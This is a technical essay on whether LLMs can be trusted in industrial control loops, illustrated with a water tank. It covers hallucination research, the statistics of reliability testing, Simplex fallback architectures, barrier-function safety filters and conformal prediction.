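### Repeatability, continuity and correctness

People use "non-deterministic" loosely for several complaints. An engineer may mean that a model lacks repeatability, so the same input can give different outputs. But the underlying worry may be that the model lacks continuity (similar inputs give similar outputs) or correctness (the output is right for the situation). Batch-invariant kernels and seeds provide only repeatability.

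The gain of the water tank's simple controller makes its output continuous. When the level drops by a centimetre, the controller opens the valve by a further 0.4 percentage points. An LLM has no gain, so even if it always gave the same answer to the same input, it could answer with a valve opening of 40% at a level of 3.00 metres and 90% at 2.99 metres. An engineer who tested it at 3.00 metres could not be sure what it would do at 2.99 metres.

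Temperature zero can make such jumps sharper. Suppose that, as the level falls by that centimetre, the probability of "40%" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and the probability of "90%" rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The valve command then more than doubles because the model always picks the likelier option, even when the probabilities have barely changed. A jump isn't always a fault. The high-level trip is meant to act abruptly at 4.5 metres, but an engineer chose that level.

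Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, give an example from Idaho National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre. They asked an assistant based on GPT-4o, in three different wordings, for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in nuclear plants. The answers were 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. This isn't a clean test of whether small changes in wording produce only small changes in the answer, because the assistant may also have varied on identical wording and all the questions came in one conversation. The spread is only about 2%, and all three values are reasonable at room temperature.

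More seriously, none of the answers mentioned temperature. The alloy's stiffness falls to 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000°F (about 1,090°C), so an engineer who used 208 for a part that hot would overestimate its stiffness by two-thirds. When Lybeck and colleagues asked the assistant what most affects the figure, its answer was temperature, which is correct. If every phrasing of the question had produced 208, repeatability and continuity would have improved, but the answers would still have omitted temperature.

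Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic testing can hide this kind of weakness. Models that looked perfectly reliable in single runs on standard prompts often failed on reworded, reordered or noisy versions of them. The researchers conclude that developers should generally aim for a stable distribution of answers instead of identical ones. That is good advice for testing, where engineers want to find bad answers, but less persuasive for a running plant, where repeatability lets investigators replay an incident. A plant can get both benefits by testing with many samples and reworded inputs, then locking the configuration for operation.

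Randomness by itself doesn't disqualify a controller either, which is a problem for guidance that relies on determinism. Sampling-based predictive control, an established method in robotics, uses the same sample-and-score approach as control with a diffusion model. On the tank, it might draw 1,000 random sequences of valve openings for the next ten minutes, calculate the water level each would produce, and favour those that keep the level closest to 3 metres. Two runs might start with openings of 52% and 53%. That difference is tolerable because the controller checks every candidate against an explicit model of the tank, so a sequence that would cause an overflow scores badly. An LLM's answer isn't checked this way unless engineers add such a check.

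### How often models hallucinate

*All evaluations*, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, includes a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. In the current results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. The leaders differ because a model can reduce its hallucinations by declining to answer. This is presumably how LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%.

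Four per cent is far below the rates of around 28% that Cummings cited for older models, though the tests aren't comparable. The figure also can't be used to predict hallucination rates on other tasks. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 prompts designed to provoke hallucinations in code, many of them involving software components that don't exist. The models treated the component as real on 94% of prompts when it was a JavaScript package and 33% when it was a Java function. The largest models did better, at 87% and 15%. An operator who mistypes a sensor's name and asks an LLM for its recent readings is making a similar request.

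Lybeck and colleagues also found a gap between a published hallucination rate and performance on a particular task. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% on a public leaderboard. But when they asked their GPT-4o assistant for the top five publications on microreactors, it listed one book that doesn't seem to exist and credited another to the wrong person. One prompt can't establish a rate, but it shows why a plant would have to measure its own rate. None of these tests required a model to interpret live sensor readings or choose a valve position.

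### Why models hallucinate, and whether it can be stopped

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the main theoretical account, which attributes hallucination to how models learn and how developers grade them. In initial training, a model learns to produce text like the text it has seen. Some facts follow a pattern it can learn, but others are arbitrary. "Pump 3 was installed in 2011" and "Pump 3 was installed in 2012" are equally plausible, and a model that never learned the date has no basis for choosing between them. If it has to name a year, it will sometimes name the wrong one. Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors arise from ordinary statistical pressure.

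Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most tests reward guessing. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* points on average, so guessing always raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost *k* points, guessing would raise it only when *p* was greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With a penalty of nine points, a model should answer only when its answer is more than 90% likely to be right. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want to change how the most influential benchmarks are scored.

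Changing the training reward helps reduce hallucination. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model by giving an admission of uncertainty the same reward as a correct answer. On one set of factual questions, the model then declined 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Most of its answers were still wrong, but it mainly declined questions it would have got wrong.

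Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) summarises several proofs that it can't. One type of proof starts with a numbered list of every possible model. In a world where the true answer to question 1 is something model 1 doesn't say, the true answer to question 2 is something model 2 doesn't say, and so on, every model on the list gets at least one question wrong.

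*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) sets out the replies to proofs that hallucination is inevitable. Other researchers have proved that good enough data and training can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, and a model can avoid many wrong answers by saying "I don't know". These results don't contradict the proofs of inevitability, because a model could be wrong on infinitely many possible questions but almost never on the ones people ask. The paper itself makes a more practical argument for inevitability, that a model in an open world must generalise to situations its training data didn't settle.

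This argument is more relevant to a power station than the one based on an imaginary list of models. A plant has finitely many sensors with finitely many possible readings, so a theorem about infinitely many questions doesn't rule out a model that handles every reading correctly. But pumps wear, contractors change the piping, and sensors fail in ways nobody has recorded. Good performance on last year's data may not carry over to those conditions.

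Abstaining can prevent hallucinations, but it also withholds valid answers. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, notes that a system that never answers never hallucinates, and proves that avoiding errors trades off against guaranteeing answers in certain formal domains. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulates a similar trade-off. Cutting the hallucination rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers, even though the simulated model's confidence matched its accuracy well overall.

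Answering every version of a question consistently doesn't prevent hallucination either. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues showing that any system that always answers and stays consistent across rewordings will hallucinate infinitely often on certain classes of problem, including one in basic arithmetic. Like the other proofs, this one gives no error rate for a real plant.

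In a control loop, "I don't know" also has to lead to some action, because the valve is always in some position. Engineers could design the system to hold the last setting, shut the inlet or hand over to a fallback controller. On the water tank, handing over to the simple level controller would usually be enough. But the model is most likely to abstain in an unfamiliar emergency, which is also when the fallback may be weakest.

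### What a majority vote can fix

Engineers often deal with unreliable components by installing three and following the majority. Suppose a model chooses a bad valve opening 5% of the time. If three models err independently, at least two of them must err together to mislead the vote, and the probability of that is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

If three models each have a 5% error rate and their errors are independent, taking a majority vote lowers the error rate to about 0.7%. If all three make the same errors on the same inputs, it stays at 5%. Even a modest overlap removes much of the benefit.

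| How the three models' errors are related | Majority is wrong | Bad decisions a day, at one decision a minute |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.7% | 10 |
| One percentage point of the 5% shared by all three, the rest independent | 1.5% | 21 |
| All shared | 5% | 72 |

A single model does make independent errors when it samples at random. In the temperature example, the LLM's most likely answer was 40%, but it drew the bad answer of 90% with probability 0.05. A vote among three separate draws would remove most of these errors. But if the probability of drawing 90% were 0.60, two or more of the three draws would be wrong about 65% of the time, so voting would increase the error rate. A fully repeatable model would return the same answer in all three runs.

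Using different models is better, but they share errors too. In the tests for *Refusing the Impossible*, 11 of the 270 prompts fooled all 17 models and another 22 fooled 16 of them. On all 33 prompts, at least two of any three models would have been fooled, so a majority vote would have given the wrong result. Only ten prompts fooled none. On the rest, the models disagreed to some extent, so a vote could catch some errors, though far fewer than calculated for independent errors.

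Operators can therefore get the same output from the same input if they freeze the configuration and accept some loss of speed. Voting can also remove many random errors. Neither method helps when a model consistently misjudges a particular situation.

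## How much testing a safety claim needs

A model can pass 1,000 tests without a failure and still fail later. One that errs on average once in 10,000 decisions would pass all 1,000 about nine times in ten. Passing every test only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and halving that limit takes twice as many tests without a failure.

### From a clean record to a failure rate

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability *p*, and one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit comes from finding the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

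(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any higher failure probability would make the clean record less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%.

If a controller runs continuously and fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is exp(−λ*t*). Setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/*t*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *t* hours without a failure. For 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/*t*. A single failure during the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/*t*. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test alone can't show that.

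The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. It limits dangerous failures per hour for a function that works continuously, and per demand for one that the plant needs no more than once a year. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists the per-demand limits in its guide to the levels. The 3/*n* and 3/*t* bounds give the amount of testing each limit requires.

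| SIL | Continuous: dangerous failures below | Clean hours needed | Time for one unit | Low demand: dangerous failures below | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 in 10 demands | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

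The table's two measures lead to very different testing requirements for the water tank. To meet SIL 3, a model that replaced the high-level switch would have to handle 3,000 demands without a failure. Each demand would have to be a realistic overfilling, with the sensor faults and odd operating states that would accompany a real one. An experiment with 2,000 runs, the size of one on a simulated reactor, could support a failure probability of 1 in 670 at best. Researchers at NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, point out that for functions a plant needs more than once a year, the process-industry standard allows either measure and doesn't explain how to choose.

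### Fleets, simulators and updates

A thousand identical tanks running the same model would collect 30 million hours in under three and a half years. Developers of driverless cars build up mileage in the same way. Even a large fleet is too small for the strictest requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

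A simulator can run faster than the plant, which shortens testing most for slow processes. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, assumed that each simulated decision took a tenth of a second. At that speed, testing a system that makes ten decisions a second would still take 1.14 million years, but testing one that decides once an hour would take 32 years, and one that decides once a day about 16 months. They gave this speedup little weight because the systems they cared about were fast.

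Many plants change slowly, though. If an LLM sets the tank's valve once a minute, 30 million hours contain 1.8 billion decisions. At one second per answer, simulating them would take one computer 57 years or a thousand computers about three weeks, which is expensive but possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own work on the subject, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks the answers does so correctly.

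The simulator may also leave something out. Suppose that once in a million hours a sensor fails in a way nobody programmed into the simulator, and the model always responds by overflowing the tank. The real failure rate is then at least ten times the SIL 3 limit, but the simulation would never show this failure, however long it ran.

The count also applies only to one version of the model. A new prompt, a retrained network or a different set of sensors may introduce failures that the old version didn't have, and an LLM that its supplier replaces every few months would never finish a test lasting years. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports that assessors currently either carry over the whole record or throw it away. The paper calculates partial credit for a driverless car that moves from winter to summer conditions. If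 the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. This suggests that an old record may be worth little even when the change looks harmless. The car's software stayed the same, so the figure doesn't cover a retrained model.

### Why testing alone can't support the highest claims

Littlewood and Strigini had reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by a different route. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours is then:

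*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After one year without a failure, the observer should see a 50% chance of a second such year and only a 9% chance of ten more. To be 50% confident of a million failure-free hours, the observer must either first watch a million failure-free hours or already have strong beliefs about the system's reliability from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini show that with only 1,000 hours of testing, the observer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

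Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because frequent faults show up early, while later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also create a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

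Redundancy doesn't avoid the need for lengthy testing either. A majority vote among several programs helps much only if they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that showing this takes as much testing as the original claim. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and a shared failure occurs once in 10 million hours. A team could test for 100 years, see no shared failure and wrongly conclude that the programs never fail together.

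None of this sets one limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini meant that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. They complained in 2011 that people credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

### What better statistics can add

Later researchers have mostly tried to make proper use of what an assessor knows before the test. Bayesian statistics expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors could defend a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only a few beliefs they can defend, such as a 90% chance that the failure probability is below one in 10,000, and then calculate the worst conclusion consistent with those beliefs.

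Assuming the worst about what an assessor is unsure of often increases the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only the broad outline of that belief and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. After one failure, the number is 52,000 to 63,000, because Salako and Muhammad count the failure against the program even if someone has since fixed the fault.

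The method reduces the testing needed when the design itself provides strong evidence. Suppose inspection and proof make an assessor 90% sure that the tank's simple trip logic contains no fault. Even on the worst assumption about the other 10%, about 750 demands without a failure, a quarter of the usual 3,000, would make the assessor 95% sure that the logic meets the SIL 3 limit. Nobody could start with a similar belief about an LLM, because measurements already show that LLMs make mistakes. This reply to the classic arguments is therefore much more useful for justifying the switch than for justifying a model that might replace it.

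Rare-event simulation requires fewer tests because it makes dangerous conditions common in the simulator, then scales the results back to their real frequency. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks on one day in 10,000. If a model completes 3,000 simulated days with a stuck sensor without failing, it probably fails on fewer than one such day in 1,000. Stuck sensors would then cause fewer than one failure in 10 million days. Showing this by testing ordinary days at random would take 30 million days. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such methods typically need a validated simulation or detailed data.

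The method works best when failures cluster in conditions that engineers can name. A conventional controller is easy to analyse in ordinary conditions, so engineers can concentrate on testing faults. An LLM might also invent a reading in ordinary conditions, which the 3,000 stuck-sensor tests don't cover. Cummings's complaint that nobody can predict when hallucinations will occur matters most here, because engineers who have no idea where the failures are must go back to sampling all conditions.

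Another proposal is to deploy a system in stages, so that operation without failures at low risk supports a slightly riskier next stage. Salako and Muhammad call this confidence bootstrapping. It limits harm while evidence accumulates, but a SIL 3 claim still needs about the same total amount of evidence.

### Matching the tests to the plant

All these calculations assume that the tests contain the same kinds of cases as real use, in the same proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%.

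Software engineers call the right mixture of test inputs the operational profile. For the tank's simple controller, they could estimate it from a few years of records of level and demand. An LLM that reads only those numbers has roughly the same profile. If it also reads shift notes, alarm messages and typed questions, nobody could write down its profile, because there is no list of possible notes and their frequencies. Restricting what the model can read therefore strengthens the statistical evidence more than adding tests does.

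Old records are also limited as tests of a controller because they don't show how the system would have responded to different actions. If the model had opened the valve wider at 08:00, the level at 08:10 would have been different, so the recorded readings stop applying once the model's action differs from the recorded one. This is less of a problem for a demand forecast, since the town uses about the same amount of water whatever the model predicts.

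Tests can also repeat one another. On a calm day, an LLM that decides once a minute makes 1,440 decisions in almost the same situation, and these provide far less evidence than 1,440 independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, shows that an assessor who starts with too little confidence may end up with even less after a long run without failures, because the tests may only have repeated an easy case.

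### Whether randomness makes testing harder

The basic calculation is the same whether or not a model's answers are random. Butler and Finelli explain that a program without any randomness still fails at unpredictable times because the plant feeds it unpredictable inputs. One model for the tank might always be wrong on the same one in 1,000 possible readings and right on the rest, while another has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong on every reading. In a test on randomly chosen readings, both fail on average once in 1,000 trials, so 3/*n* applies equally to both. The calculation requires that the failure rate stays stable and that the test draws answers the same way as the plant will.

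Randomness makes a particular case harder to check. One run shows what the first model does at a level of 4.5 metres, while testers would need 3,000 runs of the second model at that level without a failure to show that its failure probability is below one in 1,000. But the first model's advantage matters little when a plant has too many combinations of readings to check one by one.

Safety engineers have argued before about programs whose running time varies at random. On a mailing list for the profession, Broster wrote in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* that engineers can calculate the probability that such a program misses its deadline, and that it can be well below one in a billion per hour. Kästner (2015) answered that he would rather choose a predictable design and prove that it always meets the deadline. Broster's calculation is possible because engineers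 understand where the variation comes from. An LLM computes the probability of the next token, which is not the probability that the resulting valve position is safe.

### Crediting a model beyond its tests

Engineers rarely rely on sampling alone for ordinary equipment. If a beam holds ten tonnes, they expect it to hold five. Likewise, because the tank's simple controller is continuous, each test is also evidence of how it will behave at nearby untested levels.

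Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software generally lacks this continuity, and that it fails on odd combinations of events rather than under heavier loads. With conventional software, engineers can at least read the rules and reason about untested cases. Wiesbrock argues that a trained network has no such rules to read. Training adjusts its parameters to fit examples, so a tester who finds a wrong answer can't locate the faulty step or tell which other inputs share the fault. Until someone can explain why a model answers as it does, passing a test is mainly evidence of how the model handles inputs drawn from the same mix as the test cases.

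Littlewood and Strigini proposed designing plants so that no complex program has to be that reliable. In 1993, British nuclear guidance already barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose an independent trip on the tank fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Overflows then stay below one in 10 million hours if the model causes a dangerous rise in level less than once in 10,000 hours. Showing this takes 30,000 hours without such a rise, or about three and a half years on one tank and four months on ten.

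## What can be proved when a model's influence is limited

With an independent trip, the tank's operators can accept a less reliable model, but they still have to measure how often the model causes trouble. Other designs avoid that measurement. The model can propose any command, but a separate mechanism restricts what reaches the valve, and engineers prove that the restricted system is safe even when the model hallucinates. The proof's conditions mostly concern the plant, its sensors and the restricting mechanism.

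### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture pairs an untrusted controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. A monitor checks the plant every cycle and hands control to the simple controller before the plant becomes unsafe. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that designers decide when to switch by defining a safe region of operating states and, inside it, a smaller recovery region from which the simple controller can always keep the plant safe. The untrusted controller can take any action that keeps the plant in the recovery region.

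An LLM could set the water tank's valve once a minute, with the simple level controller as the fallback. Suppose the water must stay below 4.5 metres and the valve takes 30 seconds to close. In the worst case the inlet is fully open and the town draws nothing, so the level rises 30 centimetres a minute. The level could rise 30 centimetres before the next check, and at most another 15 while the valve closed. A monitor that hands control to the fallback at 4.05 metres therefore keeps the water within the limit. The fallback will close the valve, because its rule sets the opening to zero at 4 metres and above.

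This argument does not depend on the LLM, so it would hold even if the model always answered "100%" or an attacker had taken it over. *S3A* (2012) uses Simplex to protect a plant from malware in its main controller, and reports that engineers have also used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics. Nuclear plants and Waymo's driverless cars also check complex systems from outside. The plants use simple logic devices to guard equipment that cannot be verified, and the cars use a validation layer.

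This protection works only while the monitor and the fallback are running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design covers only faults in the complex controller. If the controller, monitor and fallback share a computer and its operating system crashes the monitor, the protection is lost. S3A therefore puts the monitor and the fallback on a separate chip, for much the same reason that IEC 61511 separates safety systems from control systems.

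A second LLM would make a poor fallback, because it might share the first one's faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor instead. But some machines have no adequate fallback that is simple enough to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two responses. One is to choose a very simple manoeuvre and verify it thoroughly. For example, Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The other is to simulate the backup during operation, check each trajectory it produces, and always keep the latest one that passed.

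*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a design of the second kind is safe even when nobody has verified either controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks flying groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision.

Simplex doesn't make the untrusted controller useful. If the LLM kept driving the tank's level towards 4.05 metres, the fallback would control the tank much of the time and the operators would gain little from the LLM.

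### Cutting a command down to size

A safety filter can alter a single command without taking control away from the model. One common type uses a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, use this condition:

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now)

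The designer chooses γ, the largest share of the remaining margin that one step may use up. For example, a taller, narrower tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, a level limit of 10 metres and no outflow. The margin *h* is the distance from the water to the limit. At a level of 8 metres, *h* is 2 metres, and with γ = 0.2 it must be at least 1.6 metres after the next 60-second step. The water may therefore rise by at most 0.4 metres, which allows an inflow of 0.8 cubic metres, or about 0.013 cubic metres a second.

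If a model proposes an inflow of 0.05 cubic metres a second, the filter cuts it to 0.013. An inflow of 0.01 would pass unchanged. The proposed inflow would raise the water to 9.5 metres within the minute, which wouldn't cause an overflow but would use three-quarters of the margin in one step. With γ = 1, the filter would allow the full 0.05.

If the model always commanded the largest allowed increase, the level would rise by 0.4 metres in the first minute, 0.32 in the second and about 0.26 in the third. After ten minutes it would be 9.79 metres, and it would never reach 10. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the general result that a system that starts in the safe region stays there if every command meets the condition. This is because if *h* is zero or more now, (1 − γ) × *h* is also zero or more, so the next *h* can't be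 negative.

Finding a suitable *h* is easy for one water level but hard for a plant with many interacting limits. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) compares barrier functions with two alternatives. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the dangerous states to find the states from which the plant can still stay safe in the worst case, but the calculation becomes unmanageable as the number of variables grows. A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead in every cycle. It looks for a plan that is close to the model's proposal and breaks no limit, then carries out only the first step.

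Jun and Joa tested predictive filters in a simulated car park. The learned driving policy assigned a probability to each of four manoeuvres, one for each parking space. In 50 of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the manoeuvres that were most likely at the start. A filter that followed only the most likely manoeuvre never reached a space in those 50. In the illustrated run, it stopped the car near the wall, while the unfiltered policy crashed. Jun and Joa's own filter, which weighs all four manoeuvres together, reached a space without a collision in 99 of the 100 scenarios when it planned two seconds ahead. In the remaining scenario, the car stalled beside an obstacle.

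These results show why the choice of safe region matters. A stalled car in a car park harms nobody, but a filter that kept a reactor's coolant valve from moving could cause an accident. The simulated car followed the same equations the filter used to plan, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when those equations are wrong.

### Where the guarantee breaks

The filter depends on the measured state of the plant, and Zeng and colleagues assume that a full measurement or estimate is available at each step. If the sensor on the narrow tank reads 1 metre low, the filter keeps the reading below 10 metres while the water approaches 11. If the sensor sticks at 8 metres, the filter allows the water to rise another 0.4 metres every minute, and it reaches the limit after five minutes. The gauge at Buncefield stuck in the same way. In both cases every command meets the barrier condition for the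 measured level, so only a separate measurement would reveal the fault.

An inaccurate model of the plant causes a smaller breach, provided that the inaccuracy is small. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) covers the case in which engineers prove safety on a simplified model that differs slightly from the real system. The guarantee then weakens from *h* ≥ 0 to:

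*h* ≥ −*L* × *e* / γ

Here *e* is the largest error in one step, and *L* is how strongly *h* responds to a change in the state, which is 1 for the tank. Suppose a worn valve lets in an extra 0.001 cubic metres a second that the filter doesn't account for. This adds 3 centimetres a minute, so with γ = 0.2 the water can rise 15 centimetres above the limit. An engineer who knew the size of the leak could allow for it by setting the filter's limit at 9.85 metres. A smaller γ keeps the water further from the limit in normal operation, but it also corrects an excess more slowly, so at γ = 0.05 the breach could reach 60 centimetres.

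The calculation assumes that the filter can lower the level, which requires a drain. At 15 centimetres over the limit, the filter calls for a fall of 3 centimetres a minute, which exactly cancels the leak into the tank. Without a drain, the filter can only shut the inlet, and the leak fills the tank until it overflows.

The proof requires that every safe state have at least one available command that meets the condition. The town's tank has no such command if demand stays above what the inlet can supply, and a filter can't change that. A badly chosen γ can also rule out acceptable commands. Zeng and colleagues warn that a small γ is safer but may leave the filter with no permissible command, so the designer also has to decide what the system does in that case.

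All these failures would also occur with a conventional controller behind the filter. With the filter, engineers don't need to predict an LLM's mistakes, but they still have to establish that the sensors work, that the plant model is accurate enough and that a safe action exists.

### Forecasts that may be wrong

Limits on commands don't settle how far a conventional controller should rely on a generative model's forecast. Suppose the model predicts a change in the town's demand, and the controller adjusts the inlet in advance to cancel a share λ of it. Demand then rises by 10 litres a second. The imbalance that remains is 10 − λ × forecast:

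| Share of the forecast used (λ) | Forecast of +10 (correct) | Forecast of −10 (wrong direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |

Using the whole forecast removes the imbalance when the forecast is right and doubles it when the forecast has the wrong sign. Engineers often penalise the square of an error, because large deviations do disproportionate harm. If the forecast is right three times in four and has the wrong sign otherwise, the average squared imbalance is 100 with λ = 0 or λ = 1, and 75 with λ = 0.5. Partial trust is therefore better than either extreme in this example, although it removes less of the imbalance when the forecast is right.

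*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analyses this trade-off for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state, the control action and an outside disturbance. The controller tries to minimise a penalty, the sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. Its performance is measured by the ratio of its penalty to the lowest it could have achieved had it known every disturbance in advance. A controller is consistent if this ratio is low when the forecasts are perfect, and robust if the ratio stays bounded whatever the forecasts are. Fully trusting the forecasts gives perfect consistency, but a bad enough forecast can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Ignoring the forecasts is robust but gains nothing from good ones.

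For a fixed λ, Li and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most:

1 + 2‖*H*‖ × min{ λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/*C*, 1/*C* + λ²*W*/OPT }

OPT is the lowest possible cost, ε measures the forecast errors, and *W* measures the size of the forecasts. *H* and *C* depend on the plant and on how the designer weights the costs. In the first expression, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the effect of forecast errors to a quarter, but adds a penalty for only partly using a good forecast. With λ = 0, the forecasts have no effect and the ratio can't exceed 1 + 2‖*H*‖/*C*.

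Consistency and robustness cover only perfect forecasts and the worst case. Li and colleagues describe a rule that trusts the forecasts completely until their accumulated error passes a tiny threshold, then ignores them for good. It scores almost perfectly on both measures but is nearly useless, because no real forecast is perfect. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) finds the same weakness in other algorithms of this kind, whose worst-case performance can collapse after an arbitrarily small forecast error. A survey, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), adds that an algorithm with the best possible combination of the two measures may still perform poorly when errors are small. A plant engineer therefore needs a guarantee that covers the size of error the forecasts usually have.

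The best λ depends on how good the forecasts will be, which the operator rarely knows beforehand. Li and colleagues designed a controller that adjusts λ by comparing past forecasts with what happened. Its cost ratio stays bounded however large the forecast errors are, as long as the disturbances and forecasts don't vary too much over time. In simulations of a robot following a path and of a charging station for electric cars, the controller did nearly as well as one using the best fixed λ chosen with hindsight.

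These theorems limit the total cost but don't rule out an overflow. The 2021 analysis has no maximum water level, so a controller could overflow the tank once and still have an acceptable total cost. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) extends the approach to nonlinear plants with hard limits. It assumes that from every permitted state, some action keeps the plant within its limits for every disturbance in a known range. A safety filter needs the same condition, and learning how far to trust the forecasts doesn't ensure that it holds.

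Learned trust also adjusts late, because Li's controller can score a forecast only after the forecast period ends. If a generative model predicted demand well for months and then missed a major peak, λ would be high just before the model's worst error. For the town's tank, a minimum reserve of water protects better against such an error than any rule for adjusting λ.

### What conformal prediction promises

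A scheduler could hold a more suitable reserve with an estimate of how wrong a forecast might be. Conformal prediction provides this estimate from the model's past errors, without examining the model itself. Suppose the operators have 99 past forecasts of the morning peak. They sort the errors by size and find that the 90th smallest is 6 litres a second. If today's forecast is 24 litres a second, the method gives a range of 18 to 30 and guarantees that such ranges contain the true value at least 90% of the time.

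The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that today's error could equally well have appeared anywhere among the past ones. If that holds, today's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when it is ranked by size with the 99 past errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee applies whether the forecast comes from a neural network, an LLM or a guess, but a bad forecasting model produces a wide range.

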